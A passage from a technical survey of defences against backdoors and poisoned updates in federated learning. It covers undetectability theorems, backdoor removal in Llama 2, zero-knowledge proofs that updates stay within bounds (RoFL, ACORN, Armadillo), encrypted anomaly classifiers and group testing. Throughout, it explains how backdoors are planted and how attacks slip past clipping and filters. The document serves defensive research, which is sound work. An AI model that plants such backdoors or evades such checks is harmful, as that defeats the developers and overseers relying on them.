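Here λ is a security parameter, roughly the length of the attacker's secret key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any such power. Any efficient test would therefore flag honest and backdoored models almost equally often. There are two versions of the theorem:

| What the tester can examine | Models covered | Assumption |
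|---|---|---|
| Only the model's answers | Any classifier | Nobody can efficiently forge digital signatures |
| The weights, the design and the training data | Certain classifiers that learn from randomly chosen features | Certain problems of finding hidden structure in noisy data are hard |

A developer holds the weights, so only the result in the second row limits what the developer can find. That result covers a narrow class of models, although Khilar describes later theorems that extend undetectability to some image models and deeper networks. The attacker in these theorems builds the model or controls the randomness of its training. A malicious device only sends an update, which the server averages with updates from other devices, and clipping prevents that update from overriding the rest. The theorems therefore do not show that such a device could plant an undetectable backdoor. They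 matter more to an outside reviewer who does not trust the developer.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a more hopeful result for backdoors that enter only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model learns to tell triggers from other inputs through training, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and learn the distinction about as accurately as the model did. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction.

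This could help with poisoned data on honest devices, but it does not cover a malicious device that sets the numbers in its update directly. The defender also needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor and inputs that do not. Defenders often get such examples only after an incident, so the result does little to help them decide whether a new model has a backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

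A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) for problems whose correct answers have suitable mathematical properties. Their methods draw on random self-reducibility, the property that the answer to one question follows from the answers to random ones.

Suppose, for example, that the correct answer to x is 3x, with all numbers wrapping round at 101. To find the answer for 7, the defender picks a random number, say 40, and asks the model about 47 and 40. The correct answers are 40 and 19, and their difference is 21, the answer for 7. The model never receives 7, so it does not matter if 7 is a trigger. If the model is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, this procedure fails at most 2 percent of the time. Repeating it with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error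 very unlikely.

The defender can apply the theorem without seeing the weights, but must know that the correct answers follow such a rule. Advice on migraine treatment has no obvious rule of this kind, so the theorem is not yet very useful for chat models.

Practical methods work on language models but come without a proof. In *PEFTGuard*, Sun and colleagues used 5,000 clean examples to try to remove a backdoor from a Llama 2 model that judged film reviews. The most successful method, fine-mixing, blends the backdoored weights with those of the original model, then trains the result on clean data. It lowered attack success from 100 to 7.2 percent, and accuracy on ordinary reviews only from 96.9 to 96.1 percent. Training on clean data alone left attack success at 9.8 percent. Even a model that never had the backdoor gave the attacker's answer 4.6 percent of the time.

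A developer could use fine-mixing under secure aggregation, though the blending might also remove some of what honest devices had taught the model. Confirming that the backdoor was gone would also be hard, because measuring the attack's success requires the trigger. Reese and colleagues consider removing even a known backdoor completely, without harming ordinary performance, an unsolved problem, and they warn that some weakness may remain. Safety training restored lost refusals in the federated experiments on Llama 2, but Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors in earlier work by Anthropic.

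### Letting the devices test the model

The devices' data include rare inputs that a developer's test set lacks, so the developer can send the combined model to many devices. Each device tests the model on its private data and reports whether it performs well. Secure aggregation can add up these reports without revealing any individual report.

Malicious devices can falsely approve a model they have poisoned or reject a good one to delay its release. If each verdict counts as 0 or 1, ten malicious devices can change the total by at most ten. But under secure aggregation the server cannot see whether a device sent 1 or 1,000, so each device would have to prove that its number was 0 or 1.

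Even an accurate count of the votes can be hard to interpret. Most honest devices will have no data containing the trigger, so they will approve a backdoored model. If 10,000 devices vote and the backdoor affects the data of ten, the only warning would be ten votes against the model, and ten malicious devices could cast as many against a good one.

*ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs to make such reports harder to fake. Each device calculates the model's average loss, a measure of its error, on private test examples. If the loss is below a published threshold, the device sends a proof of this, and the server counts the valid proofs without learning the losses. In simulations with up to 20 devices and two small networks, each device took at most half a second to evaluate the model and produce a proof.

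The tested version proves much less than this design is meant to prove. As Commey and colleagues acknowledge, it checks only that a number is below the threshold, so a malicious device could enter any low number without running the model. A full version would have to prove the whole calculation, which could take too long for large models or weak devices. Even then, the protocol wouldn't bind a device to particular test data, so it could choose examples that the model handles well. A device could also reject a good model without proof by reporting failure.

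Average loss is also a poor measure for finding backdoors. If a device has 1,000 examples with an average loss of 0.2 and the backdoor raises the loss on one of them to 8, the average rises only to about 0.208, which is still below 0.5, the strictest threshold in the experiments.

### What a rollback leaves unknown

When a test finds a fault, the developer can replace the model with an earlier version. This protects users quickly if the earlier version is clean, but it does not show which device caused the fault. Each version differs from the next by the average of a whole round's updates, and secure aggregation lets the developer see only that average.

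Suppose the developer has kept 1,024 versions of the model and knows the trigger. If the fault persists once it appears, testing the middle version shows which half contains the first faulty version, and repeatedly halving the range this way finds it in ten tests. But 5,000 devices may have contributed to the first faulty version, and any of them could be responsible.

The search may also lead to the wrong round. A backdoor that grows over many rounds may not be noticeable until long after the first malicious update. The devices that contributed most to it may not have taken part in the round where it was detected, and earlier versions of the model may contain a weaker form of it.

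The fault may not come from an attacker. Reese and colleagues report that models can develop similar weaknesses by learning false shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass. Retraining from the earlier version could bring the fault back if it came from honest data, or if an attacker's devices are still in the service.

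## Proving that a hidden update is within bounds

Clipping limits harm in advance, unlike a rollback, which repairs it afterwards. Under secure aggregation, the server can't see individual updates, so the devices must do the clipping themselves. To prevent cheating, each device must prove that its hidden update is within the bound. The server excludes any update without a valid proof and learns only the sum of the rest.

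### Commitments

The proof must concern the same update that enters the sum. Otherwise a malicious device could prove that a small update is within bounds and then send a large one. The proof is linked to the update by a commitment, which is a number that the device computes from a secret value and sends to the server. Nobody can work out the value from the commitment, and the device cannot later substitute a different value.

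In a common kind, the Pedersen commitment, everyone agrees on two public numbers, G and H. To commit to a value v, the device picks a random number r and computes

com(v) = G^v · H^r

keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed prime. Suppose G is 2, H is 3 and the prime is 23. A device that commits to 2 with r = 3 gets 2² · 3³ = 108, which leaves 16. A device that commits to 5 with r = 2 gets 2⁵ · 3² = 288, which leaves 12. The random factor H^r hides the value. To switch values later, the device would have to find out which power of G gives H. That is easy with numbers this small and infeasible with the enormous ones that real systems use.

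Multiplying Pedersen commitments also adds the values inside them, without opening them. In the example, 16 commits to 2 with r = 3, and 12 commits to 5 with r = 2. Their product is 192, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23, and 8 is the commitment to 2 + 5 = 7 with r = 3 + 2 = 5. A server can therefore multiply the devices' commitments and check the result against the total. For an update with thousands of entries, one commitment can cover them all by using a separate public number in place of G for each entry.

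### Proving a length without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof has to meet three conditions. An honest device can always convince the server, a cheating device almost never can, and the server learns nothing except that the statement is true.

The proof of length uses the fact that every whole number from zero upwards is the sum of four squares. If an update x is no longer than a bound B, then B² − ‖x‖² is not negative, so the device can find four whole numbers for which

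‖x‖² + a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄² = B²

Suppose the update is (2, −1, 5) and its length can be at most 6. Its squared length is 30, so the gap to the squared bound is 36 − 30 = 6, which equals 2² + 1² + 1² + 0². If the last entry were 6 instead of 5, the squared length would be 41 and the gap would be −5, which cannot be written as a sum of four squares.

The device now has to show that the equation holds while keeping all the numbers secret. It puts them into one list, v, so that the claim becomes ‖v‖² = B², and commits to v. In simplified form, it then commits to a list of random numbers, d, and to the two quantities 2⟨v, d⟩ and ‖d‖², where ⟨v, d⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Only after that does it receive a random number χ. It reveals v + χd, whose squared length must be

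‖v + χd‖² = B² + χ · 2⟨v, d⟩ + χ² · ‖d‖²

The random list hides v. If ‖v‖² were not B², the two sides could be equal for at most two values of χ, and a cheating device has practically no chance of receiving one of them. In practice the device computes χ by hashing its own commitments, which makes χ unpredictable and avoids an extra exchange of messages.

One loophole remains because, as in secure aggregation, the arithmetic wraps round at some large number. If it wrapped at 101, −5 would count as 96, which is 8² + 4² + 4² + 0², and the oversized update would pass. The device therefore also proves that its numbers are too small to wrap. It adds up its entries in 128 random combinations and shows the masked totals to the server. An entry that is far too large has at least an even chance of making each total fail the check, so the probability that all 128 pass is at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. This check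 is too coarse to replace the four squares, since with 16,000 entries it could miss one that was hundreds of thousands of times over its limit.

### From RoFL to ACORN

RoFL (Lycklama and colleagues, 2021), whose experiments on common and rare inputs appeared earlier, added proofs of this general kind to the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues. EIFFeL (Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2022) allowed any check that can be written as a program. Each device splits its update into shares for all the other devices, which verify it jointly, so a device's work grows with the square of the number of devices. ACORN (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) returned to bounds on size, with much shorter proofs than RoFL's.

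RoFL and the basic version of ACORN can detect a cheating device, but the server then has to abandon the training round, so a single malicious device could keep stopping the training. A second version, ACORN-robust, removes the cheater and continues, but the server has to send messages and wait for replies more times. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) puts this at 9 to 13 rounds of messages for a single sum over 1,000 devices, compared with three for its own system.

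### One update on its way through Armadillo

Armadillo replaces the pairwise masks of ordinary secure aggregation with encryption. Each device picks a secret key s and encrypts its update x as

y = A · s + e + Δ · x

where A is a public table of numbers, e is a small random error and Δ is a large scaling factor. With A = 7 and Δ = 100, the three devices from the earlier example might send these numbers:

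| Device | Update x | Key s | Error e | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 222 |
| 2 | −1 | 8 | −2 | −46 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 531 |
| Sum | 6 | 15 | 2 | 707 |

If the server has the sum of the keys, 15, it subtracts 7 · 15 = 105 from 707 and gets 602. Rounding to the nearest hundred removes the error and leaves 6, the sum of the updates. The server never needs the individual keys. A real key has 256 numbers however long the update is, so the difficult part of the protocol handles only short lists.

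A committee of 512 randomly chosen devices supplies the sum of the keys. Each device splits its key into 512 shares and encrypts a different share for each committee member. Each member adds up the shares it receives and sends the server only the total. The server can then reconstruct the sum of the keys from these totals. Up to 76 members could pool their shares without learning anything about a key.

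In the first round, a device sends its encrypted update, its commitments and the encrypted shares. It also proves four things:

- the encrypted update contains the x to which it committed
- x is within the bounds on total length and on the largest entry
- the error e is small enough to disappear in the rounding
- the shares belong to the key that encrypted the update

The bound on the largest entry stops a device from putting its whole allowance into a few weights. It takes more work to prove than the bound on length, because each entry x needs its own equation, 4x² + a₁² + a₂² + a₃² = 4B² + 1. This makes the list of secret numbers four times as long as the update, whereas the proof of length adds only four numbers. The device combines the thousands of equations into one and proves that, using random multipliers that it cannot predict when it commits to the secret numbers.

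The server checks the proofs, discards devices whose proofs fail, and forwards the remaining shares to the committee. If a device drops out before sending its update, the server leaves it out, and there are no masks to repair. The committee can also lose some of its members.

A device whose proofs all pass might still send a committee member a share that does not match its commitment. The member then complains and proves what the encrypted share contained. The server can check this proof, so a malicious member cannot get an honest device excluded with a false complaint. In the third round, the server announces the final list of devices, and all the members add up their shares from those devices. If a few malicious members send false totals, error correction recovers the right sum.

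The privacy guarantee assumes that the server follows the protocol. A dishonest server could misuse the complaints to obtain shares of an honest device's key. Ma and colleagues note that ACORN-robust makes the same assumption.

### What Armadillo costs

Ma and colleagues measured the work of one device on a single core of an Apple M4 processor, a faster chip than many phones have:

| Numbers in the update | Proof of total length | Proof of largest entry | All proofs | Data sent |
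|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 | 0.14 s | 0.38 s | 1.0 s | 166 KB |
| About 4,000 | 0.53 s | 1.45 s | 3.8 s | About 265 KB |
| About 16,000 | 2.06 s | 5.83 s | 14.9 s | 660 KB |

Most of the remaining time goes into proving that the encryption error is small. The server needs about 3 milliseconds per additional device for the smallest updates and 15 for the largest. It saves time by checking many proofs as a batch, but must check them one by one if the batch fails. A committee member's work depends on the number of devices, not the size of the update, and takes 0.04 seconds for 500 devices and 0.15 seconds for 2,000.

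Waiting for devices to reply takes longer than computing. In simulations with 1,000 devices, a complete sum took 37 to 55 seconds, of which about 36 were spent waiting. ACORN-robust took at least 203 to 341 seconds, with computing times estimated because no implementation existed. Its extra rounds add waiting time, and each one gives devices another chance to drop out, so the server also has to wait longer in every round to keep total dropouts below the same limit.

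These benchmarks measure speed, not protection against attacks. They restrict every entry to whole numbers from −6 to 6 so that updates from up to 5,000 devices fit into one sum. The change in each weight can therefore take only 13 values, and the benchmarks do not show how well a model would learn from such coarse updates.

### Proving that the server filtered honestly

Limits on size do not cover defences that compare updates and filter out the odd ones. A developer who uses such a defence can see the updates, but participants and outside reviewers have to take the developer's word for what was discarded. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, designed for institutions such as hospitals, that makes the server prove it applied the filter correctly.

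Each device scales its update to a standard length, so that only its direction remains. It commits to every entry and to the original length, posts the commitments on a public board that nobody can delete from, and gives the server the actual numbers. The server adds up the scaled updates and computes each one's cosine similarity to the total, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, if three scaled updates are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, −1), their total is (1.8, −0.4), and their similarities to it are 0.98, 0.65 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.5, the server would discard the third.

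The server then proves that it calculated the similarities correctly, applied the published threshold and averaged exactly the updates that passed. The statement covers every submission on the board, so the server cannot quietly drop one. Square roots and divisions are expensive to prove, so the proof uses an equivalent comparison. For an update w and the total t, with threshold T, the server shows that

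⟨t, w⟩² ≥ T² · ‖t‖² · ‖w‖² and ⟨t, w⟩ ≥ 0

if it accepted w, and that one of these conditions fails if it did not. A hidden 1 or 0 records each decision, and the public proofs do not reveal which updates the server rejected, or how many.

An outside reviewer could thus confirm, without seeing any updates, that the developer ran its announced filter on all submissions, but the developer itself sees everything. Lesaignoux and colleagues left secure aggregation out of their design because they thought combining all these goals was too much for one paper. Their design also keeps rejections secret, which makes it harder for attackers to learn the threshold, but an honest hospital with unusual patients would never find out that the server had been discarding its updates.

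Scaling the updates does not clip them either. After the comparison, the server multiplies each accepted update by its original length, and the protocol sets no defensive limit on that length. *VFEFL* (Cai, Han and Meng, 2025) criticises an earlier encrypted system for the same omission, since cosine similarity does not measure length. Bounding one extra number per device should add little overhead.

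In tests of six attacks, with 10 to 40 percent of devices malicious, the method lost an average of 2.7 percentage points of accuracy compared with training without an attack. Taking the median of each weight lost 2.8 points, and the researchers' earlier filter, which would be impractical to prove, lost 1.8. None of the attacks was designed to plant a backdoor.

The working prototype produced its proofs within minutes, and they took up hundreds of megabytes. For larger models, Lesaignoux and colleagues estimated the time on a cloud server:

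| Numbers in the update | Devices | Producing the server's proofs | Checking them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 s | 9 s |
| 1 million | 100 | 147 s | 86 s |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 s | 84 s |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 30 min | 14 min |

If a device might collude with the server, it must also prove that it scaled its update correctly. Producing this proof would take the device an estimated 16 seconds for 100,000 numbers and 156 seconds for a million.

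### Proving that a model passes a backdoor test

A device can also run the server's test itself and prove the result. *Preserving Privacy and Security in Federated Learning* (Nguyen and Thai, 2022) does this with a test for backdoors in image classifiers. The test assumes that a backdoor sits in neurons that are mostly inactive on ordinary inputs. The device runs its model on a set of validation examples, removes the neuron with the lowest average activity and measures accuracy again. If accuracy drops by more than a set amount, even the least active neuron was contributing to accuracy, and the model passes. Otherwise, the model still has inactive neurons that could contain a backdoor.

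To prove the result, the device splits its model into three random parts that add up to the whole. It simulates three parties that run the test jointly, each holding one part, and commits to a record of what each party received. A hash of these commitments determines which two records it must open. Two records reveal nothing about the model, but if the device faked the result, at least one of the three pairs of records is inconsistent. A faked result therefore passes with probability at most 2/3, or (2/3)^λ after λ repetitions.

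The server must also check that the tested models are the ones in the sum. It multiplies the devices' commitments and compares the product with a commitment to the decrypted total.

For a three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits, each device took more than 5 minutes to produce a proof if the server accepted a 6 percent chance of being fooled, and about 7 minutes for a 3 percent chance. Even 3 percent is too high when attackers can try again every round. At the same speed, reducing the chance to one in a million would take about 27 minutes.

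Nguyen and Thai present a theorem that a model that passes has no backdoor, but its proof assumes that the pruning test works. Their experiments measured time, traffic and ordinary accuracy, but not how many backdoors the test caught. The general approach could use a better test, though proving that a model passed would take more computation as the model and the number of validation examples grew.

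### The size of an adapter

Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo for small models and consider large language models out of scope, because training them in a federated way is generally impractical. Adapters weaken that argument, since a device only has to send the adapter. The rank-8 adapter for a single matrix in the earlier example has 32,768 numbers, about twice as many as the largest update in the benchmarks. *FedQuad* reports 6 megabytes for RoBERTa-large, which is about 1.5 million numbers at four bytes each.

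If Armadillo's costs grew in proportion to the size of the update, they would be roughly as follows:

| Update | Numbers | Time for all proofs | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter for one matrix | 4,096 | 4 s | 0.3 MB |
| Rank-8 adapter for one matrix | 32,768 | 30 s | 1.2 MB |
| Adapter for RoBERTa-large | 1.5 million | 23 min | 48 MB |

The last two rows are only a guide, because the benchmark's encryption settings allow up to about 16,000 numbers, and a larger update would need new settings or several separate encryptions. Still, 23 minutes is far longer than the median of 3 minutes Geyko and colleagues needed to train a personal adapter on a phone, though a phone charging overnight might manage it. The server would also need over a second per device, or more than 20 minutes for 1,000 devices on the same kind of processor.

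A bound on an adapter's numbers also limits changes to the model less directly than a bound on ordinary weights, because the model uses the product BA. If B and A are single numbers, 3 and 4, and an update adds 1 to each, their product rises from 12 to 20, a change of 8. If they were 30 and 40, the same update would raise the product from 1,200 to 1,271, a change of 71. To limit the effect on the model, a developer would have to account for the current adapter when setting the bound.

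### A small update can still be harmful

A valid proof shows that an update is within a bound or passes a fixed test, but the update can still be harmful. An update's length measures how much it changes the model, not what the model learns from it. In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, many-round attacks got past clipping, and every update in those attacks could have come with a valid proof. Ma and colleagues describe limits on length as a "first line of defense" that more sophisticated attacks can evade.

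With the proof, the cap on each device's influence would hold even for malicious devices, as the certificates of Xie and colleagues require. Somebody still has to choose the bound, and under secure aggregation the server cannot use the lengths of honest updates as a guide because it cannot see them. The proofs guarantee very little if the bound is too loose, but a bound that is too tight forces honest devices with unusual data to shrink their updates.

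The proof also cannot reveal faults in the data. A hospital that trains honestly on wrongly labelled scans would produce an update of normal length with a valid proof.

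## Looking for anomalies in encrypted or grouped updates

A proof of an update's length does not show what the update would teach the model. Some of the detectors described earlier look for harmful content in readable adapters, and researchers have tried to run similar checks without revealing any individual update. Some methods compute on encrypted updates. Others reveal only the sums of small groups of updates, or split the work among several computers so that none holds a readable update.

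### Scores that the server cannot read

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result. A common scheme, CKKS, encrypts whole lists of numbers and can add and multiply them approximately. It cannot divide or compare numbers directly, which makes many defences awkward to implement. Taking a median, for example, requires sorting, and sorting encrypted numbers gets very slow as the number of devices grows.

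*Dual Defense* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes DDFed, an early system from 2024. DDFed scores each device by the cosine similarity between its new weights and the previous combined model. Each device scales its weights to length 1 before encrypting them, so the server needs only multiplication and addition to compute the score. For example, if the previous combined model is (0.6, 0.8) and three devices send (0.8, 0.6), (1, 0) and (0, −1), the server multiplies matching entries and adds the products to get scores of 0.96, 0.6 and −0.8. To save time, the server compares only the model's last layer.

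The server has no key to read these scores, so it sends them all to the devices, which all hold the same secret key. Each device decrypts the scores and selects the updates whose scores are at or above the average. The average here is about 0.25, so an honest device would leave out the third update. Malicious devices may lie about their selection, so the server follows the majority. It then averages only the selected updates, without decrypting them. The devices decrypt the result and start the next round.

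The main tests used images of handwritten digits and clothing. Of the 100 devices, 30 were malicious, and each round involved 10 of the 100. DDFed kept accuracy close to normal under three attacks meant to make the model worse overall. For a network with 225,000 weights, a round took about 12 seconds instead of 10. The tests did not include backdoors, and the method fails if half the devices are malicious.

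The shared key is a weakness because a single device could give it to the server, which could then read every update. *SRFed* (2026) uses functional encryption so that the devices don't have to decrypt anything. Functional encryption can reveal the result of one calculation on a private list, such as its inner product with a public list, without revealing the list itself.

### Classifiers that run on encrypted updates

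In *Robust Federated Learning via Byzantine Filtering over Encrypted Updates*, Bendoukha, Boudguiga and colleagues (2026) keep the scores hidden from the devices as well. Each device holds a share of the decryption key, so a set number of devices must cooperate to decrypt anything. The server runs a classifier on each encrypted update and uses the encrypted output as that update's weight in the average.

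The classifier learns from simulated misbehaviour. For each kind, the researchers ran 25 training runs of 50 passes through the data. At every pass they computed one honest update and one bad update from the same starting point, which produced 2,500 labelled examples per kind. The runs used different starting weights and data mixes, and the backdoor runs also varied the trigger's position, size and meaning.

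To judge an update, the classifier takes the change in a single layer, condenses it to 8 or 64 numbers and calculates a score. A smooth curve turns the score into a weight P between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the update looks honest. The new combined model is then

new weights = Σ nᵢ · Pᵢ · θᵢ / Σ nᵢ · Pᵢ

where θᵢ is the model that device i trained and nᵢ is its number of examples. An update with P = 0.05 counts one twentieth as much as a fully trusted one.

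The table gives each classifier's F1 score, which falls when the classifier misses bad updates or flags honest ones. The times are for a laptop processor.

| Misbehaviour | Task | F1 score | Time to run the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Traffic signs | 90.3% | 6.8 s |
| Training in reverse, to increase the error | Photos | 94.1% | 6.4 s |
| Swapped labels | Predicting income | 91.5% | 24.4 s |
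| Shuffled labels | Handwriting | 89.2% | 7.1 s |

These times appear to be for a single update. At 6.8 seconds each, a server would need almost two hours to handle 1,000 updates one after another, though it could use many processors at once. The server also needs 23 to 33 seconds per round to refresh the encrypted combined model, but it can do this while the devices are training. The devices also have to decrypt the model together, which takes about 32 seconds with 50 devices and creates traffic that grows with the square of the number taking part.

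In a simulation with ten devices, five of them malicious, a backdoor worked almost every time without the filter and less than 25 percent of the time with it. But 90 percent of the malicious devices' training images contained the trigger, so their updates were probably easier to recognise than a more careful attacker's would be. Ordinary accuracy was about 5 percentage points lower than without an attack. With shuffled labels, the gap was about 10 points.

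The published method also makes the combined model's weights too small when most devices are honest. CKKS cannot divide by the total weight, so the server approximates the division. Let S be the average value of P. The server starts with 4 − 4S as its guess for 1/S and improves it twice, each time replacing the guess x with x(2 − Sx). The result is too small by a fraction of (1 − 2S)⁸. This error is zero at S = 0.5, which is roughly the value in the main tests, where half the devices are malicious. If only 10 percent were malicious and the classifier made no mistakes, S would be 0.9 and every weight would be 17 percent too small. With no malicious devices and perfect scores, the guess would start at 0 and stay there, so every weight would be 0. A different starting guess should fix this.

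The method also needs a limit on the length of updates. An update of length 300 with a weight of 0.01 moves the model as far as an honest update of length 3. The researchers' proof that training still works assumes such a limit, and they suggest the server could enforce it by clipping updates. When updates are encrypted, the proofs of length described in the previous section would be a more natural way to enforce the limit.

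### Revealing the sums of small groups

A server can divide the devices into groups and run secure aggregation separately in each one, so that it sees one readable sum per group and doesn't have to compute on encrypted updates.

In 2021, Aramoon and colleagues proposed this in *Meta Federated Learning*, or Meta-FL. The server applies existing defences, such as the median, to the group sums as if each came from one device. Honest group averages vary less than honest individual updates, so it is easier to tell what a normal one looks like. But larger groups, which protect privacy better, also dilute a lone malicious update more. Suppose honest updates typically vary by 2 and a malicious one is off by 10. In a group of 25, the malicious update shifts the average by 0.4. If the honest variation is independent, the group average typically varies by 2/√25, also 0.4, so the malicious update no longer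 stands out.

*SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) assigned devices to new random groups in every round and kept the assignment secret from the devices and the server, so that malicious devices could not coordinate within or across groups. The server sees only the leading digits of each entry in a group's sum, which is enough to notice a group whose sum is far too large. For example, it might see only that an entry of 4,837 is in the 4,800s. When few devices were malicious, the method reduced a backdoor's success to zero in most cases.

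However, Zhang and colleagues assume that attackers have to enlarge their updates, even if they spread an attack over many rounds. The later benchmark by Dao and colleagues included repeated attacks that worked without unusually large updates. This method would probably miss those attacks. It also cannot identify a malicious device, because nobody knows which devices were in the suspicious group.

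Overlapping groups can help narrow down which devices sent anomalous updates. For example, six devices could be tested in the groups {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {5, 6, 1}. If the first two groups fail and the third passes, devices 1, 5 and 6 are ruled out. If only one device sent an anomalous update, it must be device 3, the only device in both failing groups. But the results would be the same if devices 2 and 4 had both sent one.

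The server can still calculate which explanation is more likely. Suppose each device has a 10 percent chance of being malicious and the tests are never wrong. Device 3 acting alone is then nine times as likely as devices 2 and 4 acting together without it. Counting every combination that fits the results, device 3 has a 92 percent chance of being malicious, and devices 2 and 4 each have a 17 percent chance.

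In *FedGT*, Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023) used this approach, known as group testing, with 15 devices in eight groups of four. The server tested each group's combined model on 100 examples of its own. It then clustered the groups by performance and by a summary of the last layer's weights, and treated only the best-performing cluster as clean. The calculation allowed for a 5 percent chance that a test was wrong, but the actual error rate in the experiments ranged from 2 to 20 percent.

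They compared two ways of deciding whom to exclude. One excludes every device whose probability of being malicious is above a threshold, and the other estimates the number of malicious devices and excludes that many. In one experiment, malicious devices labelled photos of horses as deer. The table shows the percentage of horses that the final model called deer:

| Malicious devices out of 15 | No defence | Threshold | Estimated number | Server knows the culprits |
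|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 4.4% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 17.6% | 4.9% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 38.4% | 5.3% | 18.6% | 3.7% |

The threshold worked well throughout, although with five malicious devices it lowered overall accuracy from 78.1 to 76.5 percent. Estimating the number worked less well with five, because nearly every group then contains a malicious device. If every group did, the server would have no clean group for comparison. The researchers chose their groups so that this would happen at most 20 percent of the time with five malicious devices.

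In this experiment, the server ran the group test only once, in the fifth round, which needed about twice the usual traffic. The test would have missed any device that started misbehaving later. Catching such a device would require repeating the test, which would reveal more sums.

### Testing updates on other devices' data

A group test depends on the server having suitable test data. *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the devices' own data, which may include examples that the server's test set lacks. Each device supplies a small sample of its training data, and several computers jointly test every update on other devices' samples without being able to read the updates or the samples.

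This works through secret sharing, which Armadillo uses for its keys. For example, a device can split the number 5 among three nodes as 40, 77 and 90, which sum to 207, or 5 if the numbers wrap round at 101. The nodes can add and multiply shared numbers by working on their parts and exchanging messages, and they reconstruct only the final result.

For an update from device i and a sample from device j, the score is the change in accuracy:

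score = accuracy of device i's model on j's sample − accuracy of the previous combined model on j's sample

If there are 100 devices and up to 10 may be malicious, the nodes test each update on samples from 21 randomly chosen devices. They drop the five highest and five lowest scores and average the other 11, which limits the effect of devices that supply misleading samples. The sum includes the 90 updates with the highest averages, except any that exceed a length limit based on the median. The nodes do all this on shared numbers, so neither they nor the server learns the scores or which updates were excluded.

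The calculation is slow. Choi and colleagues measured it on a laptop with simulated network connections and ten examples from each device:

| Weights in the model | Devices | Accuracy test, fast local network | Accuracy test, slower long-distance network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 10 | 13 s | 1.8 min |
| 60,000 | 20 | 20 s | 2.9 min |
| 11 million | 10 | 4.4 min | 35 min |
| 11 million | 20 | 7.2 min | 58 min |

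Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not yet scale to many devices or large models, though the nodes could run many of the tests in parallel. A language model would be especially demanding, even if the devices trained only small adapters, because the nodes would have to run the whole model on text they could not read.

### Honest devices that look suspicious

Some of these methods exclude honest devices by design. DDFed drops every update with a below-average score, so unless all the scores are equal, it drops at least one even when no device is malicious. If the scores are spread evenly around the average, it drops about half. In the 100-device example, SLVR discards ten updates in every round, whether or not any are bad. This matters little when the excluded devices have ordinary data, since many other devices have similar data, but if the same unusual devices rank last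 every time, the model never learns from them.

*FedGT* includes an experiment on photos of skin lesions in which 2 of the 15 devices had very unusual mixes of cases. The malicious devices labelled melanomas as harmless moles. With five malicious devices, the threshold method reduced the share of melanomas that the model called moles from 39 to 18 percent. But it also excluded so many honest devices that average accuracy across the types of lesion fell to 54.9 percent, compared with 60.3 percent with no defence. Estimating the number of malicious devices worked better here, with 23 percent of melanomas called moles and an average accuracy of 61.4 percent.

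Xhemrishi and colleagues reply that excluding an honest device can improve the model if its data are badly skewed. Even with no malicious devices, their method lowered the share of melanomas misclassified as moles from 26 to 16 percent, though in a single run. Exclusion is useful when the excluded data push the model towards a harmful mistake like this. But a test set of 100 examples contains few cases of rare conditions, so the server could also exclude the only hospital with examples of a rare condition.

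Bendoukha and colleagues argue that misbehaviour usually changes an update far more than unusual data do, so they trained their classifiers on varied mixes of data. Their examples of misbehaviour are mostly drastic, such as training in reverse, and the argument is weaker for subtler harm. When Ye and colleagues trained chat models on unsafe answers, the malicious updates did not form a separate group from the honest ones.

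SLVR can adapt to new kinds of data because devices can replace their samples as their data change. In one simulation, 100 devices started with handwritten digits, and at regular intervals another 20 of them switched to photos of house numbers. Defences based on update length rejected the switched devices' updates, which were much longer, while SLVR accepted enough of them for the model to learn both tasks. However, SLVR's own length limit was turned off for this test. The devices also switched in large groups, so the samples soon included plenty of house numbers. A single unusual hospital would still have its update judged mainly on other hospitals' patients.

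Such mistakes are hard to correct when the scores stay encrypted or secret-shared, because devices are never told that they were excluded, and a reviewer cannot count the false alarms or investigate the devices behind real ones.

### New attacks and attackers who adapt

A classifier trained on known kinds of misbehaviour may not detect others. Bendoukha and colleagues trained each of their four classifiers on one kind of misbehaviour and tested it on the same kind. They also trained a single classifier on two kinds, reversed training and shuffled labels. Its F1 score was 88.4 percent on reversed training and 86.1 percent on shuffled labels, a few points below the specialised classifiers. This suggests that one classifier can cover several known problems, but it does not test an unknown one. *PEFTGuard* tested its adapter detector on problems absent from its training data, and the detector's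 accuracy was often little better than guessing.

Group tests and SLVR do not need examples of misbehaviour, because they measure whether an update makes the model worse. They can find a new kind of attack if its effects appear in the test data, but a backdoor's effects normally do not appear there.

Attackers may also know how a defence works and adjust to it. Only one of the four more recent systems faced such attackers in its experiments:

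| System | Misbehaviour in the tests | Highest share of malicious devices | Attackers who adapted to the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDFed, by Xu and colleagues | Three attacks on general accuracy | 40% | No |
| Encrypted classifiers, by Bendoukha and colleagues | Backdoors, reversed training and wrong labels | 60% | No |
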